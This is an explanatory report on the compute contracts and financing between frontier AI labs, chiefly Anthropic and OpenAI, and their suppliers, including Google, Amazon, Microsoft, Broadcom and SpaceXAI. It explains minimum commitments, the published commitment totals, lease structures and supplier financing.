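# Compute partnerships between cloud providers, chip makers and frontier AI labs, and the dependence on chip suppliers they create

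## Who designs the chips, who runs the data centres and who trains the models

A compute partnership is a long-term arrangement through which an AI developer obtains processing capacity, or compute, from companies that design chips or run data centres. Frontier labs, which develop the most capable general models, include OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Both rent or lease most of their hardware under multi-year contracts. Their few suppliers are Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom and a changing group of smaller firms. Most of the large suppliers also own shares in a lab, and some train models that compete with that lab's.

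Much of the public detail about these arrangements comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26, 2026. A US company files this disclosure document before it first sells shares to the public. According to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), Anthropic amended the filing a week later to add results for the full third quarter and some newer contracts.

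### What the chips do, and why a lab needs so many

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Running the model means repeatedly multiplying these weights by other numbers and adding up the products. A conventional processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while an accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel, with fast memory stacked beside them so that they spend less time waiting for data. Nvidia and AMD sell graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of accelerator first designed to draw video-game images. Google designed its tensor processing unit (TPU) for AI arithmetic from the start and develops it with the chip company Broadcom. Amazon has its own accelerator design, Trainium.

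Labs use accelerators in two different ways. In training, the chips process a batch of text, calculate the error in the model's predictions, slightly adjust every weight in the direction that would have reduced that error, and repeat the process with the next batch. Each chip does part of the work, and the chips have to combine their results before the next step can begin. A large training run therefore needs many similar chips with very fast links between them, and one faulty chip can delay thousands of others.

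Serving customers, which engineers call inference, requires less coordination between chips than training does. The weights stay fixed, and each request goes to one copy of the model, which may occupy anything from a few chips to several dozen. The copies don't need to communicate, so a lab can run them in different data centres and even on different kinds of chip.

Training the largest models takes a very large number of chips. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took about 940 septillion calculations to train, the highest estimate in a database maintained by the research group Epoch AI and charted by Our World in Data. About half the notable models in the database have no estimate, so larger runs may exist. An Nvidia H100, the standard accelerator of 2023, performs at most about a quadrillion calculations a second, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40% of that. At that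 rate, a single H100 would need about 75,000 years to train the model, 100,000 of them would need about nine months, and 300,000 would need about three months. Newer chips are a few times faster, but since 2010 the number of calculations that go into training a notable model has multiplied by about 4.3 every year, and faster chips alone do not keep up.

The final training run is only part of a lab's computing load, because labs also run experiments, most of which never become a product. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 came to $8.9 billion, most of it for research and development and less than a third for serving customers. Compute for customers has also run short, and Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that a surge in consumer use had hurt reliability at peak hours. The company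 spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to calculations in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You).

Because chips differ so much, the industry usually states the size of a deal in gigawatts of electrical power. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. PitchBook (2026) put Anthropic's first contract for SpaceX's Colossus data centre at more than 220,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts. That is about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of cooling and networking, so a gigawatt would power roughly 700,000 such chips.

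### The layers of supply

Four kinds of company are involved in producing a frontier AI model. The chip designer (Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, or Google with Broadcom) develops the accelerator but has no factory to make it. A foundry manufactures it, using high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. All these designers rely mainly on TSMC in Taiwan. A cloud provider buys the finished chips, installs them in data centres and rents out their use. The lab writes the training software, trains the model and sells access to it.

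A few large cloud companies own most of the installed chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* credits Google, the largest owner, with around a quarter of all compute sold since 2022. About three quarters of Google's share is in TPUs, while the other big owners rely mostly on Nvidia. When Epoch AI launched its tracker of chip owners, Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI) was the only frontier developer with a separate entry.

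Real deals can involve more parties than this scheme suggests. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces one deployment of more than a gigawatt of TPUs for Anthropic. A company that exists only for this transaction borrows from investors, buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. At a site called Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf builds the data centre and leases it to Fluidstack, a neocloud (a newer, smaller cloud provider), and Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for operating the machines. Four more sites follow the same pattern. The two companies that designed the TPU also act as guarantors, Broadcom for much of the debt on the chips and Google for Fluidstack's rent.

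Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported from the October filing that Anthropic uses the name Anthropic Direct for leased chips in dedicated facilities, and expects this route to take a growing share of its compute investment. The route makes Anthropic less dependent on cloud providers that are also its competitors, but does much less to reduce its dependence on chip designers.

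Google is the clearest example of a company that works in several layers at once. It designs the TPU, rents it out through Google Cloud, owns part of Anthropic, and competes with Anthropic through Google DeepMind's Gemini models. Epoch AI notes that Google's compute is split between DeepMind, other internal uses and outside cloud customers. While Anthropic is renting a TPU, DeepMind cannot train on it. Amazon similarly designs the Trainium chip, runs the AWS cloud, owns part of Anthropic and has its own models. Microsoft runs the Azure cloud and holds stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. All three also buy Anthropic's models, for their own use or to build into products.

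Nvidia, a chip maker, sells GPUs to cloud providers and labs and invests in both, including in the neocloud CoreWeave and in Anthropic. More unusually, SpaceXAI, the lab behind the chatbot Grok, now rents computing capacity to a rival lab, Anthropic. The software developer Willison (2026) pointed out that SpaceX's share prospectus describes Anthropic as a customer for capacity at two sites, Colossus and Colossus II.

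### From one partner to many

The first partnership of this type began in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. The following year Microsoft announced a supercomputer for OpenAI with 10,000 GPUs, which was very large for the time. The exclusivity lasted until January 2025.

Anthropic's financing agreements with Google and Amazon go back to 2023 and 2024, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), and each company supplied its own chips. Anthropic and Amazon launched Project Rainier, one of the largest clusters of accelerators in the world. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis expected Amazon's largest Trainium campus to hold just under a million Trainium2 chips.

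The scale changed on October 23, 2025, when Anthropic announced a plan to use up to one million TPUs (*Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services*). It described the deal as "worth tens of billions of dollars" and expected it to bring well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, attributed the choice to the price-performance that Anthropic's teams had seen with TPUs "for several years". One million is a ceiling, and the announcement contained no minimum. Google Cloud was also supplying capacity to OpenAI, as Constellation Research's *Anthropic to use Google Cloud TPUs as it diversifies capacity* points out.

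Within weeks, on November 18, Microsoft and Nvidia joined Anthropic's suppliers and investors, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. That month Anthropic also announced the building programme that led to the Fluidstack sites. In April 2026 Google Cloud (2026) promised multiple further gigawatts of TPUs from 2027, partly through its own cloud and partly through Broadcom. Amazon agreed to supply up to five gigawatts later that month, and SpaceX signed in May. In total, Anthropic contracted for 14.8 gigawatts in eleven months, having previously reserved only one or two, according to ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026), a Russian report based on reporting by The Information.

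OpenAI spread its purchases across several suppliers, announcing deals with AMD, Broadcom and Amazon in October and November 2025. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put OpenAI's compute commitments at about $750 billion by September 2026.

Anthropic can fairly be described as independent of any single cloud provider or chip designer, but not of any single manufacturer, because TSMC makes the main accelerators of all four designers. The trade publication Converge Digest therefore went too far when it concluded in June 2026 that Anthropic had "decoupled" its model development from any single bottleneck in the supply chain.

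### Contracted and running

Nearly every large number in this field refers to promised capacity. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), a study of the electricity behind Anthropic's compute, counts 15 gigawatts under contract by October 2026 but identifies specific sites for only 5.9 to 9.6 of them.

It is harder to establish how much capacity was running. Anthropic was using more than one million Trainium2 chips in April 2026 and expected nearly a gigawatt of new Trainium capacity by the end of the year. The leased TPU racks had begun to arrive by August, with deliveries scheduled in about 16 stages over a little more than a year. SpaceXAI's capacity was due in full in December. The Amazon and Google capacity planned for 2026 and the first Colossus contract add up to more than 2.3 gigawatts, not counting the Trainium chips already in use, SpaceXAI's later contracts and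 whatever Microsoft supplies. Even double that figure would be less than a third of what Anthropic has signed for.

Supply is growing fast. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Broadcom doubled its shipments of TPU compute in a single quarter. But the accounts show the same gap as the gigawatt figures. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, compares the roughly $321.4 billion of leases that Anthropic had signed but not yet begun at the end of June 2026 with the $482 million it spent on property and equipment in the preceding six months. Some of the promised capacity may never arrive. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) explain in *Anthropic, Amended* that, by the count in the November amendment, roughly a quarter of Anthropic's commitments by value either carry termination rights or depend on conditions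 such as the supplier's ability to raise money or find a building. The contracts with AMD and the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda all carry conditions of some kind.

The table shows the position in December 2026. Anthropic's rows draw on its filing and announcements. Dated entries for OpenAI, Meta and the French lab Mistral record what the companies announced at the time. Some of it may have been delivered since and now belong in the "running" column.

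| Lab | Chips | Supplied through | Running | Contracted or announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trainium | Amazon | Over one million Trainium2 chips in April 2026 (Anthropic) | Up to 5 GW, nearly 1 GW of it due by the end of 2026 |
| Anthropic | TPU | Google Cloud; leased racks at Fluidstack sites | Long-standing use on Google Cloud; leased racks arriving since summer 2026 (Epoch AI) | Up to one million TPUs, with well over 1 GW due in 2026; multiple GW from 2027 (Google Cloud) |
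| Anthropic | Nvidia GPU | SpaceXAI, Microsoft | Colossus capacity since May 2026 | Full SpaceXAI capacity due in December 2026 (Zinner); Azure capacity into 2033 |
| Anthropic | AMD GPU | AMD | Among the chips Anthropic's scheduling software covers (Forlini); amount unknown | Conditional purchase (Cape Fear Advisors) |
| Anthropic | Neocloud capacity | Nscale, Lambda | No figure | Conditional on financing (Nscale) or, for much of it, a facility lease (Lambda) |
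| OpenAI | Mainly Nvidia GPU | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon; also Google Cloud (Constellation Research) | In use at Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | Amazon capacity due by the end of 2026 (November 2025) |
| OpenAI | AMD GPU | AMD and cloud partners | No figure | 6 GW, starting in the second half of 2026 (October 2025) |
| OpenAI | Own design, with Broadcom | Broadcom | No figure | 10 GW by the end of 2029 (October 2025) |
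| Google DeepMind | Mainly TPU | Google | An unknown share of Google's own chips | Supply comes from the parent company |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia GPU | Its own sites, Colossus and Colossus II | In use, with part rented to Anthropic | No figure |
| Meta | Mainly Nvidia GPU | Its own data centres; rented cloud capacity (Epoch AI) | Its own chips in use | CoreWeave capacity (September 2025) |
| Mistral | Nvidia GPU | Microsoft; its own site in France | Azure capacity since 2024 | 18,000 Grace Blackwell systems for the French site (June 2025) |

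## What a lab promises when it buys years of computing capacity

Most of the capacity that Anthropic has signed for does not exist yet, so its contracts have to settle who pays if the chips arrive late or if Anthropic turns out not to need them. In the largest contracts, the supplier bears most of the cost of late delivery, and Anthropic bears most of the cost of weak demand.

### From reservation to bill

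A lab reserves computing capacity by signing a contract with a cloud provider. The provider agrees to supply a set amount of capacity, and the lab agrees to spend at least a set sum, called its minimum commitment, over a period of years. *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (Mercer, 2026) reports that Anthropic typically secures capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available.

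The provider then delivers the capacity in blocks, or tranches, as it finishes buildings, connects power and installs chips. Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that a minimum commitment becomes revenue for the provider only as it hands over each block. Under Anthropic's contracts with the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda, fees likewise start once the supplier has delivered the capacity and Anthropic has accepted it, according to *Anthropic披露巨额算力采购承诺* (2026) from the Chinese business site 每经网.

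From then on, whatever the lab spends counts towards the minimum. If its spending over the contract's life falls short, the lab pays the difference, which is called a true-up. If it spends more than the minimum, it pays for what it used. In other words, the lab pays whichever is larger:

total payment = max(S, M)

Here S is the cost of the lab's actual usage at the contract's prices, and M is the minimum.

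Suppose a lab commits to spending $10 billion over five years at $2 per accelerator-hour, enough for five billion hours. If demand is lower than expected and the lab uses only three billion hours, or 60%, it pays $6 billion for usage and a $4 billion true-up to reach the minimum. Each hour used then costs $3.33, two thirds more than the contract price. Whenever usage falls below the minimum, the effective hourly price is the contract price divided by the fraction of the minimum used, so it would be $2.50 at 80% and $4 at 50%.

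The rule also makes additional hours free for a lab that expects to fall short of its minimum, because each one adds $2 to the usage bill and takes $2 off the true-up. Such a lab has good reason to use the capacity, perhaps by starting another training run or cutting prices to attract customers. It also has little reason to buy from anyone else, since even a very cheap rival chip would add to its spending. The lab owes the same amount whether chips are idle because customers left or because it paused a training run on safety grounds.

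Real contracts are more complicated than the formula. Zinner notes that Anthropic's true-ups for Google and Amazon are subject to "certain adjustments and exceptions". How often the supplier checks for a shortfall also matters, because a lab that has to meet a minimum every year can't make up for a slow start in later years.

The firmness of a minimum commitment depends on the grounds for cancellation. If a lab can leave on three months' notice, a ten-year total is closer to a forecast of spending than to a debt.

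### The Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI contracts

The amounts below for the three cloud providers come from Anthropic's amended filing of November 2, 2026, and the SpaceXAI terms come from the October 26 filing. An "uncured material breach" is a serious failure to perform that the supplier does not fix.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | If Anthropic uses less | How the contract can end early |
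|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays a true-up | Google's uncured material breach |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays a true-up | Amazon's uncured material breach |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic still owes the minimum | Microsoft's uncured material breach; Anthropic can also cancel any tranche that Microsoft has not delivered |
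| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | Anthropic can give notice | Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |

The three cloud minimums add up to $276.2 billion. Sean spreads each one evenly over its term and gets about $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11.0 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft, for a total of roughly $34 billion a year. Anthropic's minimum with Amazon is equivalent to about 19% of the $578 billion in contracted future revenue that Amazon reported for its cloud business at the end of September.

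Some of the amounts grew quickly during 2026. Reuters saw a confidential draft of the filing in September. Its report, which KSL published as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026), gave minimums of $111.1 billion for Google and $31.4 billion for Microsoft. By October 26 these had risen to $114.5 billion and $44.9 billion, and Google's rose again a week later. Amazon's stayed at $110 billion.

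The SpaceXAI deal grew fastest. It started in May at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). The September draft had a ceiling of $84.5 billion, and the October filing raised it to $120.5 billion. With all the Nvidia-based capacity running, which Anthropic expected in December, the bill comes to about $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year. That is more than the yearly average of the three cloud minimums combined.

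But only a small part of the $120.5 billion is firm. If Anthropic gave notice on both agreements as soon as their initial periods ended, its last payments would fall around the end of June 2027. Seven months at the full rate, starting in December, would total about $22 billion, less than a fifth of the maximum. This flexibility also creates a risk for Anthropic, because SpaceXAI can end the agreements on 90 days' notice too, and Anthropic usually needs at least a year to line up new capacity.

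### Why the published totals differ

Press figures for Anthropic's commitments range from about $475 billion to $900.9 billion. Most are correct for the commitments they include. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives three different totals from the same version of the filing.

| Total | Version of the filing | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $389.9 billion (Kahn) | October 26 | Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI |
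| About $475 billion (Kahn) | October 26 | The same four, plus Nscale ($44.6 billion) and Lambda ($41.3 billion) |
| $518 billion (KSL) | Confidential draft, reported September 29 | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, AMD and the Broadcom equipment lease |
| $542 billion to $567 billion (Forlini) | October 26 | $417 billion of contracts, plus TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 |
| Up to $750 billion (Kahn) | October 26 | Cloud contracts plus deals to lease chips |
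| $895.4 billion (Rijo) | November 2 | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September 30 |
| $900.9 billion (EconoTimes) | November 10 | All purchase and lease obligations, updated |

The smaller totals are easy to reproduce by adding up the individual deals. In the September draft, for instance, the amounts for the six partners come to $518.2 billion. The Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom contracts make up $413.7 billion of that, which matches Anthropic's statement that about 80% of the sum was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

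The gap between these totals and the November ones is harder to explain. The three clouds, SpaceXAI, Nscale, Lambda, AMD and the Broadcom lease come to roughly $664 billion, which leaves about $230 billion. Much of this is probably rent for data centres, because the payments run to 2045, while none of the named deals with a published end date lasts beyond April 2036. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists a twenty-year lease that would fit this explanation, for about 401 megawatts at a TeraWulf campus in Kentucky.

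Anthropic has agreed to buy more TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion, but excludes this from its table of obligations because the amount depends on delivery, pricing and other conditions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) puts all the estimated compute payments outside the $895.4 billion total at $150 billion to $175 billion. Including them would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

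Conditional and cancellable contracts make up $213.8 billion of the November 2 total, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The remainder, about $682 billion, is the best available estimate of what Anthropic would owe if it changed its plans and its suppliers met their obligations.

Forlini's press report that Anthropic signed a $417 billion compute deal with various providers on December 31, 2025 is almost certainly wrong. Anthropic signed with Microsoft in November 2025, with Google in March 2026, with Amazon in April and with SpaceXAI from May, so it could not have signed all these deals on that date. Anthropic's 2025 accounts closed on December 31, and the $417 billion is more likely the sum of contracts it signed after that date, which companies commonly disclose in a note to their annual accounts.

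An earlier press report of a $200 billion, five-year commitment to Google is also hard to reconcile with the filing. Zinner, who had cited that report, declined to call it mistaken after reading the October version, because the two figures may cover different agreements.

### Why sign so early

Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 suggest how expensive it can be to buy compute late. The company spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, about half its compute bill for the quarter. According to the filing, as quoted by Rijo, this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the change mainly on the short-term compute and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching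 programme. Anthropic would have broken even if the short-term capacity had been about 11% cheaper.

This is good evidence that long contracts were cheaper in 2026, a year of shortage, but not that they will be cheaper in 2030. If chip supply catches up with demand, short-term prices could fall below what Anthropic has agreed to pay, and it would still have to buy the minimum amounts at above-market prices. Amazon's contract also spans ten years and several generations of chip, so its cost will depend heavily on how the two companies price the newer ones.

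Early commitments look even better when revenue grows, because reserved capacity costs the same regardless of revenue and so takes up a smaller share of it. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were roughly double its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of it in the first half of 2026. Zinner reports that, according to the filing, the ratio improved because revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity booked in advance. The ratio then rose from about 48% in the second quarter of 2026 to 58% in the third, as Anthropic bought extra capacity at short notice.

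Anthropic's main argument for buying capacity years ahead is scarcity. It told investors in the September draft that future demand for advanced AI would probably exceed supply and be "limited principally by the availability of compute". A lab that waits for customers may find that a competitor has already taken the chips. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a conference in December 2025 that too little capacity could send customers to competitors and too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay. The company therefore planned around a scenario near the 10th percentile of growth, which it expected to exceed about nine times out of ten.

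That would be a very cautious policy. The newsvendor problem is economists' standard model for ordering stock before demand is known. Let *u* be the profit lost on each unit the buyer is short, and *o* the loss on each unit left over. The buyer maximizes expected profit by ordering enough to meet demand up to the percentile *u* / (*u* + *o*). Anthropic earned a little over two dollars of revenue per dollar of compute in the second quarter. Leaving aside its other costs, a missing dollar of capacity and an unused one would each cost it about a dollar, so under this model it should plan for median demand. Planning for the 10th percentile makes sense if an unused unit does nine times as much harm as a missing one. That is plausible for a company that could go bankrupt if it ordered too much but would only grow more slowly if it ordered too little.

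It is unclear whether Anthropic still follows the policy. Amodei described it months before the company signed its current contracts with Google and Amazon, and its commitments are now far larger. They would still fit a 10th-percentile scenario if its forecasts had risen just as fast, which is possible given how quickly revenue grew in the first half of 2026.

### Paying the bills

According to the November 10 version of the filing, $70.7 billion in contracted payments falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, up from $69.8 billion in the November 2 version. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion at a yearly rate. At that pace, the payments due in those 12 months would exceed its revenue.

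Anthropic can nevertheless afford that year. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and had another $14.8 billion in undrawn credit. Its share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). About 3% of the shares on offer came from existing shareholders and the rest from the company, based on figures in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

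The following years are more demanding. The November 10 version projects $451.6 billion of obligations before the end of 2030, which leaves about $117 billion a year after the first 12 months. To keep compute at 55% of revenue, Anthropic would need to average around $213 billion a year in revenue, three times its current rate. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, similarly concludes that annual revenue has to reach the hundreds of billions.

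If revenue stopped growing, a rough calculation from the third-quarter accounts suggests that Anthropic would run out of money before 2031, even if it bought no further capacity. At that quarter's rate, it would take in about $288 billion by the end of 2030. Its costs other than compute, excluding donation charges, would be about $96 billion, and its contracted compute bills would be $452 billion. That leaves a shortfall of some $260 billion, against $213 billion of cash, investments and proceeds from the share sale. But the SpaceXAI agreements are very large and easy to exit, and cancelling them in 2027 could save Anthropic tens of billions of dollars, possibly enough to close the gap.

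Anthropic's revenue could fall rather than stay flat, because its customers have committed to little future spending. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use. Kahn reports that many of them can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than a sixth of the compute bills due in the year from October. To reduce this mismatch, it has been offering business customers discounts if they sign non-cancellable, multi-year deals with a minimum spend, much like the deals its own suppliers have obtained from it.

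So far customers have used their freedom to buy more. Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending around nine times as much as a year earlier. But growth is slowing. Revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, then rose by 47% in the third. Williams considers it an open question whether the slowdown was a pause or a sign that demand for products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is nearing saturation. The shortage of compute may be part of the explanation, since Anthropic can't sell capacity it doesn't have. If so, growth should pick up in 2027 as new capacity is delivered. If it doesn't, Anthropic will still have to pay for that capacity.

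### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI has made commitments on a similar scale, but outsiders know much less about its obligations under them. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years, starting in 2027. In October, Microsoft announced that OpenAI had contracted to buy an additional $250 billion in Azure cloud services. OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion agreement with Amazon in November 2025, and the two companies expanded it by $100 billion over eight years in February 2026. If all of these deals stand as announced, they account for most of the roughly $750 billion that OpenAI had committed by September 2026.

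The Oracle contract averages about $60 billion a year, well above Anthropic's combined minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The public figures don't show whether the $300 billion is a true minimum, how OpenAI could get out of the contract, or what happens if Oracle delivers late. The same details are missing for OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic's $900.9 billion total doesn't establish that it is more heavily committed than OpenAI, whose total is $750 billion, because Anthropic's figure includes chip leases and up to twenty years of rent, and nobody has published a comparable breakdown for OpenAI. The $500 billion often quoted for Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme, is even less comparable, because KSL describes it as a plan whose costs OpenAI expects to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX.

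Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion commercial backlog, or around $280 billion. Under US accounting rules, a supplier generally can't include revenue in its backlog from years in which the customer can cancel without a substantial penalty. OpenAI's Azure commitment is therefore probably firm, more like Anthropic's contracts with the large clouds than its agreement with SpaceXAI. But the backlog figure doesn't show whether OpenAI can drop tranches that Microsoft fails to deliver, as Anthropic can.

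A firm contract does not guarantee payment. If a supplier's largest customer runs out of money, the supplier has a legal claim to the full minimum payment, but it may do better by agreeing to spread the payments over a longer period or take back some of the capacity. Its willingness to do so depends partly on whether another customer wants the chips.

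## How Google, Broadcom and Amazon finance the lab that uses their chips

A supplier that worries about a customer's ability to pay can also finance the customer, as Google, Broadcom and Amazon have all done with Anthropic. This is called supplier financing, and it can take the form of equity, loans or credit.

The financing and chip deals came at about the same time. Google agreed to buy about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in March 2026. Broadcom's credit agreement took effect on March 31, and on April 6 Anthropic (2026) announced that it would take multiple gigawatts of new TPU capacity from Google and Broadcom, starting in 2027. Amazon's latest investment and its contract for up to five gigawatts also date from April. The companies probably negotiated the financing and the capacity together.

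### Leasing TPUs through Anthropic Direct

A cloud provider charges one price for chips, buildings, power and staff. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic pays for each separately. Partners provide the buildings and power. For instance, the financial group Macquarie and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, are paying for new US data centres that they will own and Anthropic will rent, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*. Anthropic leases the TPUs for five years at a cost of $125.2 billion before interest.

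Anthropic's chip leases tie it to TPUs for about five years, but some of its other contracts tie it to the sites for much longer. Global Data Center Hub found 20-year power deals in Anthropic's filing. When a chip lease ends, Anthropic could in principle fill the same halls with another supplier's accelerators.

The new capacity is roughly 3.5 gigawatts, on top of the gigawatt due in 2026, according to a Broadcom securities filing described in Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. Broadcom separately committed to designing and supplying Google's TPUs through 2031. A May 2026 funding announcement on GIC's website lists five gigawatts from Google and Broadcom together. The other 1.5 gigawatts presumably come through Google's own cloud.

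Broadcom has to pay for making the chips long before Anthropic has finished paying rent on them, and outside lenders cover much of the gap. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) sets out the largest of these deals, announced on the day Anthropic published its filing. It works like this:

1. The banks and Blackstone, an investment firm, commit the money to a new company that exists only for this transaction.
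2. That company buys accelerators and networking equipment from Broadcom.
3. It leases the equipment to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027.
4. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders.

First-lien lenders have the first claim on the equipment if the borrower defaults, and Blackstone, which holds a second lien, is paid after them. Broadcom provides "residual value support" for an amount equal to the first-lien debt. In such an arrangement, the supplier promises to cover some or all of the shortfall if the used equipment is worth less than an agreed sum.

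An earlier financing vehicle, which bought the TPUs for the Fluidstack sites, has a similar design. Cape Fear Advisors put the vehicle's debt at about $35 billion, $29 billion of which Broadcom guarantees.

So Broadcom gets its sales revenue early but keeps much of the risk. If Anthropic stopped paying, someone would have to find a new user for several gigawatts of used TPUs. The most obvious candidates are Google and companies that already write software for TPUs, a much smaller group than the users of Nvidia GPUs.

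### Paying the rent in notes

Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's rent, about a third of the $125.2 billion lease, in convertible notes. These are loans that can turn into shares under stated conditions. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contract, which Anthropic published as an exhibit to its filing.

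An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom a quarterly fee under the equipment lease. Anthropic can pay in cash or issue a note for the amount and pay later. The agreement rules out any cash payment to Anthropic under the notes, so Anthropic can use this credit only for Broadcom's chips, not for salaries, Trainium capacity or Nvidia GPUs. This makes it the most restrictive of the three suppliers' arrangements.

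The notes carry 9% interest a year. The rate is 13% for a note that Anthropic issues during what the contract calls a Breach Period. Anthropic doesn't pay the interest in cash either. Each quarter's interest becomes part of the principal, and the next quarter's interest accrues on the larger sum. For a note of size P at yearly rate r, the debt after t years is:

debt = P × (1 + r/4)^(4t)

At 9% annual interest, charged at 2.25% a quarter, $1 billion of rent owed on the note grows by $22.5 million in the first quarter and $23.0 million in the second, reaching $1.093 billion after a year. If Anthropic makes no payments for five years, it owes about $1.56 billion, of which $561 million is interest. At 13%, it owes about $1.90 billion after five years.

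Those sums apply if the note stays a loan. If it converts, Broadcom gets shares, and its return depends on the conversion price. Rijo notes that Anthropic blacked out several conversion prices in the published contracts, along with Google's revenue targets and the capacity units behind Amazon's milestones. Outsiders therefore can't tell how generous the terms are or how hard the conditions are to meet.

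Anthropic has little reason to use the notes soon, because it has plenty of cash and 9% is a high rate to pay for money it doesn't need. The company told investors it expected to sell no notes before going public, according to *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report published by KSL. The facility makes more sense as insurance for a year in which bills come due faster than revenue comes in.

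The facility has a serious gap as insurance. Certain failures to pay or perform could make a substantial part of the lease due immediately, and the same defaults would limit Anthropic's use of the notes to cover it. Suppose that Anthropic still owed $80 billion of rent when it defaulted, and that the contract made three quarters of that due at once. Anthropic would need $60 billion immediately, just when Broadcom could refuse most of its notes. The facility is therefore much more useful if Anthropic sees a shortage coming and draws on the credit before it misses a payment.

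Broadcom also has some security in cash. In April 2026, Anthropic deposited money for Broadcom's benefit in a restricted account, and it may have to add more in certain circumstances. Anthropic still owns this cash but can't spend it freely.

### Google's shares and revenue targets

Google's financing is simpler, because Google pays in cash and receives shares. Zinner reports from the October filing that, under the March agreement, Google bought about $10.0 billion of non-voting preferred shares and promised up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. Anthropic had drawn none of the $20 billion by June 30.

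According to Rijo, Google can tie $30 billion to revenue targets. That figure may include money Google had already paid, so $20 billion is the better guide to what Anthropic could still request in October.

The first $10 billion would cover a little over seven months of Anthropic's average minimum payments to Google. The published terms don't require Anthropic to spend the money at Google, but this makes little practical difference, because money from an investor frees up Anthropic's other funds to pay for compute.

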